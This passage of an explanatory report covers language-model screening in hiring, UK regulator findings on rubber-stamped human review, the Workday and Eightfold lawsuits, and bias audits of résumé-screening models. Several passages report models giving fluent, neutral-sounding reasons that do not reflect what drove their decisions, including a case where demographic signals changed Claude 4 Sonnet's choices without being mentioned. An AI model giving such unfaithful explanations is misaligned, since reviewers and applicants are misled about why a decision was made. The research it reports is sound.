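# Language model decisions in hiring, education, insurance, healthcare and content moderation without meaningful human oversight

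## Automated decisions by language models and what human oversight means

A large language model (LLM) is a computer model, trained on text, that reads and writes free text. Most people know LLMs as chatbots, but organisations also use them to score, sort or decide cases such as job applications, exam scripts, requests for an insurer to pay for treatment, prescription renewals, and posts that may break a platform's rules. Older scoring software does similar work, and some of the most important disputes concern that software or systems whose makers have not disclosed which type they are.

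Organisations usually name a person as the decision-maker. That person may study each case and overrule the system when it is wrong, or may have only a few seconds per case, no access to the underlying file and little practical freedom to disagree. The job title doesn't show which is true, so a useful first step is to establish what the software does and where a person could intervene.

### How a language model decides a case

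*Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models* (Pesch, 2025) describes how training enables a model to answer questions. Developers give the model incomplete sentences, it predicts the missing words, and the training process adjusts its internal numbers, or parameters, to improve the predictions. Further training uses pairs of questions and answers, or people's feedback on the model's replies. The finished model continues the text it receives with words that are likely in that context. To get a decision, an organisation gives the model a text that combines the document to be assessed, the criteria and a request for a verdict, and the model's continuation contains the answer.

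*AI-Assisted Application Review*, the recruitment software company Ashby's instructions for its customers, describes a working system for reviewing job applications with a language model. The employer first writes criteria for the job, each with a short title and a prompt that instructs the model. Ashby advises customers to write as if for a junior recruiter, with one skill per criterion, and to include only what a résumé can prove. The software can also suggest criteria from the job advertisement. It checks criteria for clarity and for breaches of equal employment rules, but the employer can ignore its warnings.

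The model then assesses every active candidate against every criterion, which takes between a few seconds and a few minutes for the whole pool. For each criterion it returns "meets", "does not meet" or "undecided", with written reasoning that the recruiter can open. Another column shows the percentage of criteria each candidate met, so a candidate who lacks an essential licence can have the same percentage as one who lacks a minor preference. The recruiter can sort by that column, filter by the result on any criterion, and apply one action to everyone left in the list. Human reviewers can enter their own ratings, which Ashby keeps separate, but the process doesn't require anyone to open a résumé before a bulk action.

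The form in which an employer asks a language model to judge applicants can affect the result. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four LLMs on 210 résumés built for 14 job roles, each résumé with a known pattern of qualifications. The models judged them in six ways, including pass or fail, a numerical score, a criterion-by-criterion assessment and a ranking. Numerical scores generally followed changes in qualifications better than pass/fail verdicts did. When the models compared two résumés, the order of presentation significantly changed which one they picked. An applicant would have no way of knowing which method an employer had chosen.

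In the last step, the organisation turns the model's answers into outcomes. It either sets a threshold and refuses or sets aside whatever falls below it, or ranks the cases and works down from the top. The same steps apply when a model assesses an essay against a marking scheme, a treatment request against an insurer's coverage criteria, or a post against a platform's rules. A person may look at the case before the outcome takes effect, afterwards, or not at all.

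### Language models, predictive models and fixed rules

The simplest automated system applies a rule that somebody wrote in advance. For example, a shop decides which payment cards it takes, and the till accepts or rejects each card accordingly. Anyone can read such a rule and check whether the machine followed it, but the rule handles only the cases its author foresaw. Older recruitment software that searches résumés for keywords misses a qualified person who used other words. *Agentic AI for Human Resources*, by Yuksel, Anees and colleagues, contrasts this kind of software with LLM assessment.

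A predictive model learns its standard from past data. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4.2 million applications that passed through one such system between 2018 and 2022. The vendor, pymetrics, had applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and appetite for risk. For each client, it trained a model on the play of at least 50 current employees in the role, compared with random profiles from its database. The score, between 0 and 1, reflected how closely an applicant's play resembled that of existing staff. The system labelled applicants who scored below 0.5 "do not recommend". A given model always produced the same score for the same play, and it gave no reasons for the score.

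An LLM can judge free text against criteria written in ordinary language and needs no record of past employees, so an organisation can start using one in an afternoon for tasks that used to require a human reader. It also writes fluent reasons for its decisions, but these may not be faithful, meaning that they may not name what caused the output. Pesch notes that nobody can trace with certainty how a particular input led to a particular output, and Roy and colleagues found that the decisions of the models they audited often diverged from their stated justifications. The audit tested whether decision, evidence and reasons agreed with one another, but even perfect agreement would not have shown what happened inside the model. A reviewer who reads only the model's explanation therefore has little independent evidence that its decision is right.

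Two ordinary-language instructions with the same meaning can also yield different results. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 LLMs 880 items to judge, each under two wordings of the same instruction, such as asking whether a statement was "factually correct" or "accurate". Models can also answer differently when given identical wording twice, so the researchers subtracted that variation. Rewording reduced agreement by about 6 percentage points on questions of fact and about 18 points on ratings from 1 to 5. The drop on ratings varied widely between models; it was 6 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 33 for the older Llama 3 8B.

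People are sensitive to wording too, but apparently much less so. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) estimate that rewording lowers agreement for human raters by roughly 0.1 on kappa, a statistic on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their LLM judges fell from 0.89 under an unchanged prompt to 0.40 or lower on average when the prompt was reworded. Several of those models are now old, and both studies had models judge texts such as summaries and chatbot answers, where no one's job or treatment was at stake. Chen and Xiao (2026) tested small open models on résumés in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, varying the presentation while keeping the qualifications constant. Llama-3.1-8B reversed 29.6% of its choices between paired candidates, and Mistral-7B reversed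 41.4%.

A model's verdict can also stay the same when the meaning of the criteria changes. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers took 1,000 health conversations and reversed the criterion for judging the answer, which should have reversed every verdict. The verdict reversed in 16.8% of pairs with answers by Gemma and 32.2% of pairs with answers by LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so clumsy reversals may explain some of the failures. Better design can at least reduce the sensitivity to wording. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), translating the criteria into a locked scoring specification and then adjusting the distribution of scores kept results fairly stable when the researchers reordered or reworded the criteria.

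Employers that all use the same model may reject the same people, whereas recruiters with different blind spots will reject different ones. Among pymetrics applicants who applied to ten positions, Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% received a negative recommendation from all ten, more than chance would produce. Some of the vendor's models served several companies, so rejection by one company meant rejection by others using the same model. LLMs could extend the problem across sectors, since a few general models can serve hiring, insurance and education. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models tend to make the same mistakes, so changing supplier may help less than expected.

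### What makes a decision automated

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, defines decisions and significant effects in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) under UK data protection law. A decision involves some evaluation of a person's information. A shop till applying a card rule does not make a decision, because a human had already made the choice. A decision has a significant effect if it changes someone's legal rights or has a comparable impact on their circumstances, behaviour, opportunities or choices. Refusing a benefit or rejecting an online credit application qualifies, but recommending a film normally does not. The system can be simple, and the ICO's *What is ADM?* states that it need not involve AI.

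A decision about a person is solely automated when no human had a meaningful part in it, even if a human clicked a button. It is semi-automated when a human formally decides after seeing a system's score, ranking or recommendation. Both kinds can leave the same record, with a reviewer's name and a time beside the outcome.

Human oversight is meaningful when a person examines the case before the decision takes effect and has the competence, time and authority to change it. The ICO rules out two common substitutes, spot checks and helping to design the system. Spot checks leave the unchecked cases without review, and design happens long before anyone's case arrives. By contrast, if a manager receives an automatic flag about an employee's lateness, reviews the attendance data and then decides to issue a warning, the manager has made the decision.

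An oversight process can meet these conditions and still catch few mistakes. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) therefore judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They warn that overseers can miss errors and introduce new ones, and that a badly designed arrangement makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it.

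Rubber-stamping means approving a system's output without considering whether it is right. People who do consider it can still be affected by automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience. The briefing adds that operators may not use their authority to override a system because they take a personal risk if it later proves right. The EDPS considers a process equivalent to an automated one when people accept outputs mainly because a system produced them.

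Contestability is the affected person's practical ability to learn of a decision, get the reasons for it, challenge it and have it changed. The ICO's *Introduction* to its work on recruitment lists the core legal safeguards as human intervention, a chance to express one's view and a right to contest the decision. People can use these safeguards only if they know there is something to contest. Ashby's software lets the employer choose whether to display a notice about automated processing. When the notice is on, candidates see it only if they open an optional link below the submit button.

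### When nobody reads the bottom of the list

A ranking offered as advice can in effect reject applicants when there are too many applications for people to read. Positions in the pymetrics data drew 2,404 applications on average. At five minutes each, one person would need about 200 hours, or five working weeks, to read them all. Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend", the result for 41.8% of applications on average, as equivalent to rejection, reasoning that people could not feasibly review everyone.

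Suppose a recruiter has a ranked list of 2,404 applicants, reads the top 100 files with care and rejects the rest. The decision is semi-automated for the 100 people whose files were read, and that review may well be meaningful, but the decision is solely automated for the other 2,304. The cut-off depends on how much time the recruiter has and how many people applied, so the candidate in 101st place is rejected without anyone having judged them unsuitable.

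A recruiter who reads only the top of the ranking can remove weak candidates whom the system ranked too high, but won't see strong candidates whom it ranked too low. The system will therefore seem to err only by being too generous. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* contrasts British managers who glance at low scorers before rejecting them with a recruiter who reviews every ranked candidate's answers before deciding.

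### How much error remains after review

Simple arithmetic shows what a reviewer adds. Let e be the share of cases the model gets wrong. Let d be the catch rate, the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and let f be the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The errors left at the end are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer created:

final error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

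In 1,000 cases with e = 10% and f = 2%, the model gets 100 wrong and 900 right, and the reviewer wrongly changes 18 of the 900. With a catch rate of 30%, the reviewer corrects 30 of the 100 errors, which leaves 70 + 18 = 88 errors, or 8.8%. The 1,000 reviews reduce the total by only 12 errors. With a catch rate of 10%, the reviewer corrects 10, and the total is 90 + 18 = 108 errors, or 10.8%, which is more than the organisation would have made without a reviewer.

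Review reduces error only if ed is greater than (1 − e)f, so the catch rate must exceed f(1 − e)/e. In this example, the break-even point is 18%. It rises as the model improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil. If the model errs in 2% of cases and f stays at 2%, the reviewer must catch 98% of the errors to break even.

Telling reviewers to be more suspicious will not necessarily help. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses the task with signal detection theory, which separates a person's sensitivity (how well they can tell wrong outputs from right ones) from their response bias (how readily they report an error). More suspicion alone raises both the share of errors caught (d) and the share of correct outputs wrongly overridden (f). In the theory's textbook form, a reviewer with d = 30% and f = 2%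 who becomes suspicious enough to catch 60% of errors, with no gain in sensitivity, will wrongly override about 10% of correct outputs. If the model's error rate (e) is still 10%, the final error rate rises to about 13%. Raising d without raising f requires greater sensitivity, which better information, training or more time can provide.

The formula assumes that each case has a right answer, that a correction produces it, and that all mistakes are equally serious. Wrongly refusing a treatment may be far worse than wrongly approving one. If so, an organisation should count the two errors separately and might reasonably accept more errors in total to prevent wrongful refusals. It must also calculate d over every case, including those no one opens. If a recruiter catches 60% of the errors in the files they read, but those files contain only a sixth of all the errors, their catch rate is 10%.

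## Hiring scores in British firms and the lawsuit against Workday

Recruitment software often gives each applicant a fit score, a number or colour meant to show how well the person suits the job. Managers see the scores on a dashboard, and employers usually say that the managers choose whom to interview. During 2025 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asked employers how managers made those choices in practice. It published the answers in March 2026 in a review called *Recruitment rewired*.

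### What 37 employers told the regulator

To find employers likely to use automated recruitment tools, ICO staff searched the web, read the customer case studies on more than ten vendors' websites, and checked privacy notices and careers pages. They then picked 37 employers to cover a range of sectors, vendors and stages of recruitment. Sixteen took part in video meetings and the other 21 answered by email. Some demonstrated their software, and the ICO also received privacy notices and risk assessments. Taking part was voluntary, and the ICO stresses that this was neither an audit nor an investigation. Its conclusions rest on documents, demonstrations and the employers' own accounts.

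Most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions, because a manager made the final selection. The ICO concluded from the evidence that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions, but it judged that only 16 of the 37 (43%) were probably doing so. All 16 agreed to act on its recommendations, and it sent the others general advice. The ICO sought out firms that used these tools, so the 43% isn't a rate for British employers in general. The review also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British personnel and recruitment professionals said they fully automated rejections.

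According to the regulator, the employers mistakenly thought it was enough to have a human somewhere in the process. They required managers to review the scores and select candidates manually, but they couldn't consistently show what stopped managers from relying too much on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates ranked near the bottom.

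The review divides tools into those that score CVs and written answers, those that score personality tests or games, and chatbots that interview applicants. The chatbots may well use a language model, but the findings about managers apply to any tool that produces a score.

### How one hiring round produces different kinds of decision

In one of the ICO's case studies, the software marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can also open the candidate's answers. The manager has been trained to review every score, but starts with the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated.

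This manager has access to the answers, has had training, and apparently has the authority to move a red candidate forward, but isn't paying attention. The manager still approves each outcome, so an employer that checks only for approval won't notice the problem.

A second example, in the ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*, follows a whole hiring round. The manager first chooses the desired traits. Applicants then take a personality test, a game-like skills test or a written interview, or an AI tool assesses their written application. The tool combines the results into a fit score, automatically emails a rejection to everyone below a pass mark, and ranks the rest. Managers interview the top-ranked applicants and reject the others by hand without considering every application.

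Suppose 1,000 people apply, 300 fall below the pass mark and managers interview 40 of the remaining 700. The 300 automatic rejections are solely automated decisions. The regulator also regards the 660 rejections that managers issued by hand as solely automated, because nobody considered those applications individually. On that view, 960 people get a solely automated decision, even though the employer can truthfully say that managers handled 700 applications. Only the 40 interviewed candidates get a decision based on a person's assessment of them.

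An employer may ask whether applicants have the right to work in Britain or hold a required qualification, and let the software reject anyone who answers no. The ICO places this outside the rules on automated decisions because the tool only carries out an action that a person fixed in advance for a yes-or-no answer. A person also fixes a pass mark in advance, so the difference must be that the software has to evaluate the applicant to produce a score, whereas the applicant supplies the yes or no.

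Language models make this distinction harder to apply. Ashby's software uses a model to interpret a résumé and return "meets" or "does not meet" for each criterion. The result looks like the answer to a screening question, but the model may have misread the résumé. If an employer rejected everyone the model marked as lacking a licence, those rejections would seem to be automated decisions under the regulator's reasoning, while rejections based on the same question on a form would not be.

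The ICO expects a person to make every decision about who goes on to the next stage, so that the tool stays in a supporting role. That person must have the training and authority to overrule the tool, must be able to take account of the data behind its recommendation, and must not give the recommendation disproportionate weight. When several candidates have similar qualifications, a person should choose between them. This standard is demanding for an employer with hundreds of applicants per job, and the regulator acknowledges the difficulty, since firms buy these tools to reduce human labour.

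### Articles 22A to 22D

Article 22 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), the country's main data protection law, used to prohibit solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision was necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. An employer can now make such decisions on almost any legal ground for handling personal data, including its own legitimate interests, as long as it provides safeguards. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge.

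Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. A fit score is a form of profiling, so the more closely outcomes follow the scores, the weaker the employer's claim that a manager made the decision.

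Article 22B keeps tighter limits on sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. A solely automated decision may use this data only if the person has explicitly consented, or if the decision meets a public interest condition and is either necessary for a contract or authorised by law.

Under Article 22C, the organisation must give people information on the decisions it has made about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Article 22D allows the government to add to these safeguards by regulation. It also allows ministers, with Parliament's approval, to declare that a particular arrangement does or does not count as meaningful human involvement. A future government could therefore tighten or loosen the test without a new Act.

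Employers thus have two lawful options. They can put meaningful human involvement into every decision about a candidate, in which case these provisions don't apply, or they can automate the decisions and apply the safeguards. The first option can take far more staff time. If an employer rejects 2,000 applicants and someone spends five minutes on each, the reviews take about 167 hours. If the employer relies on the safeguards and 1% of the 2,000 ask for human review, reviewing those 20 files takes 10 hours, even at half an hour each.

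Human review on request corrects few mistakes unless many people ask for it. If 1% of rejected applicants request a review, and those wrongly rejected are no more likely to ask than the rest, reviewers can catch at most 1% of the wrongful rejections. Some wrongly rejected people may well suspect an error and ask more often, which would raise that limit.

### Safeguards that candidates could not use

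Employers in the review rarely offered the safeguards, mostly because they didn't think they were making automated decisions. The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* reports no widespread evidence that candidates could make representations, obtain human intervention or contest a decision. Two employers offered human review, but as a general way to settle disputes. Many firms also assumed that a privacy notice at the start was enough, although Article 22C separately requires organisations to provide information about each decision after making it.

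The case studies show how a written safeguard can still fail. One employer used game-like tests to decide whom to interview. It disclosed its use of automated decisions in a privacy notice that linked to a form for requesting human intervention, but it never directed candidates to the notice during recruitment. Another used a chatbot for first interviews and an AI system to score them. It emailed candidates about the decision and their right to human intervention, but had no procedure for handling requests. A third stated that its screening "may be automated" and told candidates nothing more before or after the decision.

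The ICO also asked how often rejected candidates queried or contested a decision. Employers almost always said that few did, and the ICO could not explain why. The low number is poor evidence that candidates were satisfied, because few had been told what they could contest. The review found little sign that employers explained the logic behind the tools, and no sign that they gave candidates information about the tools' accuracy.

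The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns applicants that an employer may reject anyone who scores below a set threshold before a recruiter sees their application. It says this can be lawful if the employer has a valid reason and provides the required safeguards.

The regulator has not yet finalised its detailed guidance on this. It published a draft on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that final guidance would follow in the summer, but the ICO's *Technology* list of guidance schedules it for winter 2026. On 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described it as forthcoming. By then the office had formally become the Information Commission, though it still uses the initials ICO. The ICO will withdraw the previous guidance only once the new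 version is complete, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions will follow, and Mondaq does not expect it to take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account, which gives it more force than ordinary guidance. For now, the conclusions about candidates marked red and unread rankings are the regulator's interpretation of the Act, and a court could disagree.

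### Mobley v. Workday

In the United States, applicants have tried to hold the software's maker responsible. Workday, a California company, sells personnel software that many large employers use to advertise jobs and receive applications. Derek Mobley sued it in a federal court in California in February 2023. Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and that they had rejected him every time.

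According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases, Workday first argued that it was the wrong defendant because it was a software provider that helped customers screen applicants, not an employment agency. Mobley replied that Workday was an employment agency because it had the power to control access to jobs. In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint but allowed Mobley to amend it.

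In July 2024 Judge Lin let Mobley's amended complaint proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, but rejected the employment agency theory and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Federal discrimination law covers an employer's agents as well as the employer. Mobley had alleged that employers delegated to Workday's software their traditional job of deciding which applicants to reject and which to advance. The judge distinguished that from software that mechanically applies criteria an employer has written. The ICO later made a similar distinction between a fit score and a screening question.

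Mobley's surviving claims are for disparate impact based on race, disability and age. Under this doctrine, a practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if nobody intended that and the practice doesn't mention the group.

On 16 May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary certification to a collective action on the age claim, as Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* (2025) reports. The collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and were denied a recommendation. Preliminary certification lets the plaintiffs notify these people so that they can join, and the court can reconsider it after the evidence has been gathered. The group could be very large, since Workday told the court that 1.1 billion applications were rejected through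 its software over the period, although one person may account for many of them.

The tools at issue include Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting, and Workday Assessment Connector, which handles the results of employers' tests. In July 2025 the judge also included the AI features of HiredScore, a recruitment software company that Workday had bought the year before. The rulings treat these as algorithmic or AI-based tools and do not establish whether any of them uses a language model. The legal theory doesn't depend on whether they do, since either a keyword matcher or an LLM could produce a disparate impact.

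Three more applicants, Jill Hughes, Sheilah Johnson-Rocha and FaithLinh Rowe, later joined the case as named plaintiffs. In March 2026 Workday argued that the federal age discrimination statute doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. HR Dive reports that the judge disagreed but dismissed certain California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim, while allowing the plaintiffs to correct them. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing thought that commentators had made too much of this order. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, she explains that a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss decides only whether the plaintiffs would have a legal claim if everything in their complaint were true.

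The plaintiffs corrected their complaint, and on 22 June 2026 the judge let most of the disputed claims go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, set out what the order decided:

- The claims under California's employment discrimination law survived. The plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters, which was enough of a connection even for applicants who live elsewhere.
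- Hughes's disability claim survived. It alleges that hiring algorithms can pick up indirect signs of illness, such as medical leave, and screen people out on that basis.
- Rowe's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans failed because the plaintiffs hadn't asked for permission to add it. The judge struck out, for a similar reason, a theory based on Workday's use of the tools to hire its own staff.

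Workday then tried to take the age question to a higher court. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page reported on 6 July 2026 that the judge had refused an immediate appeal, saying it would not advance the litigation. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that the age statute doesn't give applicants this kind of claim. If the appeals court for California eventually agrees, the collective loses its legal basis, however strong the evidence.

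None of these rulings finds that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. The plaintiffs still have to prove discrimination with statistics. Suppose a tool recommended 30% of applicants under 40 and 21% of those over 40, so that older applicants were recommended at 70% of the younger group's rate. The plaintiffs would have to show that the tool, rather than differences between the applicants, caused the gap. Workday could still defend the gap by showing that it arose from a reasonable factor other than age.

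Workday has tested its tools for bias, but the plaintiffs won't see the results. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results in their work. The plaintiffs will have to rely on other records. Experiments have found bias in some language models that screen résumés, but those findings can't establish what Workday's tools did.

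### Whether Workday's customers keep control

Workday has replied that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that its customers keep full control of them. This may well be true if control means the power to ignore a recommendation. The employers in the British review had that power too, but the ICO concluded that many of their managers were not using it for low-scoring applicants. The ICO's evidence comes from British employers using a variety of tools, so it can't show how Workday's American customers behaved. It does show that employers with the power to overrule the software may not use it. Records of which applications recruiters opened before rejecting them would be much better evidence of how Workday's customers behaved.

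Mobley alleges that one rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. The timing suggests that the rejection was automated, since a recruiter is unlikely to have studied his application by then. But it does not show whose criteria the software applied. An employer's own screening question could have triggered the email just as quickly, without any score or recommendation from Workday.

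The control argument also affects whether the applicants can sue together. A common effect across thousands of employers will be hard to prove if every customer configured the tools differently and its recruiters exercised real judgment. The plaintiffs can more plausibly treat Workday's system as a single practice if most customers used similar settings and followed the recommendations. Bommasani and colleagues found something similar to this at another vendor, pymetrics, where several employers shared the same models and so rejected the same people.

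### The suit against Eightfold

On 20 January 2026 Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, another hiring software company, in a California state court without alleging discrimination. Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* relies on a federal law best known for regulating credit reports, and on California's rules on consumer reports and unfair competition. By April the case was in federal court, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

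According to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold secretly gives applicants a "likelihood of success" score from 0 to 5 and compiles dossiers about them. Some applicants allegedly received labels such as "team player" or "introvert" before anyone had read their application. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also allege that the company gathers data from online sources, including social media profiles, and gave applicants no chance to correct mistakes. Lawyers' accounts of the case generally call the product an AI platform without specifying whether a language model produces the score.

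The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to companies that assemble or evaluate information about people and supply reports that others use for decisions such as whether to employ them. They must follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, show people their files on request and investigate disputed entries. An employer that intends to reject someone because of a report must first give that person a copy. If these duties apply to Eightfold's scores, an applicant could see the score and dispute the information behind it before the rejection became final.

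The case therefore depends largely on whether Eightfold fits the statute's description. Its position would be stronger if its software only processed, on an employer's behalf, what applicants had sent that employer, and weaker if, as the plaintiffs allege, it added information from elsewhere and sold employers its own assessment. Holland & Hart's *California's AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect* contrasts the Eightfold case's focus on process and transparency with the Workday case, which concerns discriminatory outcomes. The Eightfold plaintiffs don't have to show that the scores disadvantaged any group, but a victory could leave the scoring unchanged. A right to correct errors, such as a mistaken job title, is of limited help to applicants whose records are accurate but rated poorly by the model.

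### Who is responsible for a vendor's score

British and American law currently assign responsibility differently. The ICO criticised employers that sent candidates to the vendor's privacy notice, because employers are accountable for the decisions they make with a tool. It also expects developers to review the design and marketing of their tools. In *Mobley*, the plaintiffs sued only the vendor, Workday. Maatman and colleagues explain that the June 2026 order applied a 2023 California Supreme Court ruling under which an employer's agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated hiring activities. On that view, Workday could be liable under California law without plaintiffs first proving that one of its customers had broken the law.

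The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants developers to bear more responsibility. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it argues that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to identify risks. The committee wants whoever is best placed to prevent the harm to be responsible for it.

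Whether the vendor or the employer should be liable depends on whether the tool's scores or the lack of human review caused the harm. A vendor can compare its tool's scores for older and younger applicants across many customers, whereas a single employer may have too few applicants to notice a pattern. The employer sets the pass mark and decides how much time managers have, so only the employer can ensure that someone reads the applications marked red. An older applicant may suffer from both failures if the tool scores them too low and no manager opens the file. Making only one of the two companies liable would give the other less reason to fix its part.

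## Experiments on language models that screen résumés and on the people who check them

The *Mobley* plaintiffs have to use records of real people to show that a tool, rather than some difference between the applicants, caused a gap in outcomes. Researchers can avoid that difficulty by inventing the applicants. In a paired-résumé test, two applications are identical except for a name or another sign of group membership, such as membership in a student society. If the decisions consistently favour one group, that sign must have caused the difference.

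Economists first used fictitious résumés to test human employers. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent them to employers in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. A much larger study by Kline, Rose and Walters, published in 2022, sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

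### Racial bias across model generations

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the 2022 design with 14 language models in place of the employers. They took 6,006 American postings for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of candidates for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their names. Each model played a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview, without explanation.

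GPT-3.5-turbo, released in May 2023, approved candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than candidates with Black names. Because it approved 91% of all candidates, the gap is proportionally larger in rejection rates. The model rejected roughly 10% of candidates with Black names and 8% of those with White names, so a Black name raised the risk of rejection by about a quarter.

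Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after a correction for testing 14 models at once. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku.

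Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove the bias in the training data first overshot and then became more precise. OpenAI's models fit this account, since GPT-4o-mini (2024) slightly favoured Black names and GPT-5.4-mini (2026) showed no gap. But GLM-5.1, the newest model in the test, favoured Black names by 1.6 points. The reversal also depends on a single 2023 model, GPT-3.5-turbo, so it's unclear whether other models from that year shared its bias.

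An, Huang, Lin and Tai (2025) found that several language models gave higher scores to candidates with women's names but lower scores to those with Black men's names when qualifications were comparable. In research at the University of Washington, text-matching models, which rank résumés by similarity to a job description, favoured White candidates. An employer therefore can't infer the direction of a tool's bias from the year its model was released.

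An average gap near zero can also hide many decisions that depended on the applicant's name. GPT-oss-120b showed no significant racial gap, but its answers differed within 2,803 of the 24,024 pairs (11.7%). It favoured the White name in 1,382 pairs and the Black name in 1,421, so the differences nearly cancelled out. Some of these differences may be random variation between runs.

### Bias that appears in realistic prompts

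Many tests of this kind give the model little more than a résumé and a short instruction. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether the results hold when the prompt resembles one an employer would write. They first used a simple prompt that told the models not to discriminate and found almost no racial or gender bias, as earlier researchers had.

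They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. Some versions also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12%, even though the anti-discrimination instructions stayed in place. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, for example, went from 2% to 11%. Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

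An employer would find it hard to predict how the added details interacted. With a description of Meta in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6–9% when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning first, then returned when the researchers added the top-10% instruction. Removing Meta's language about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have explained the direction of the bias, made little difference.

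Karvonen and Marks picked out 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed. The model's written reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases. A recruiter who read the explanation would have found plausible, neutral-sounding reasons for the decision, and could have detected the problem only by comparing many decisions.

Hiding names doesn't fully solve this. The same researchers replaced names with membership of a college's alumni network, either at a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates linked to the Black institutions. A college also signals prestige and region, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models inferred race.

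Better evidence comes from a method for removing the bias inside the model. As a model reads, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Karvonen and Marks compared the average activations for Black and White candidates, and for men and women, in a separate set of invented cases. The difference between two averages gives a direction, u, along which the model's representation of the two groups differs. For one attribute, they replaced each activation v with

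v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

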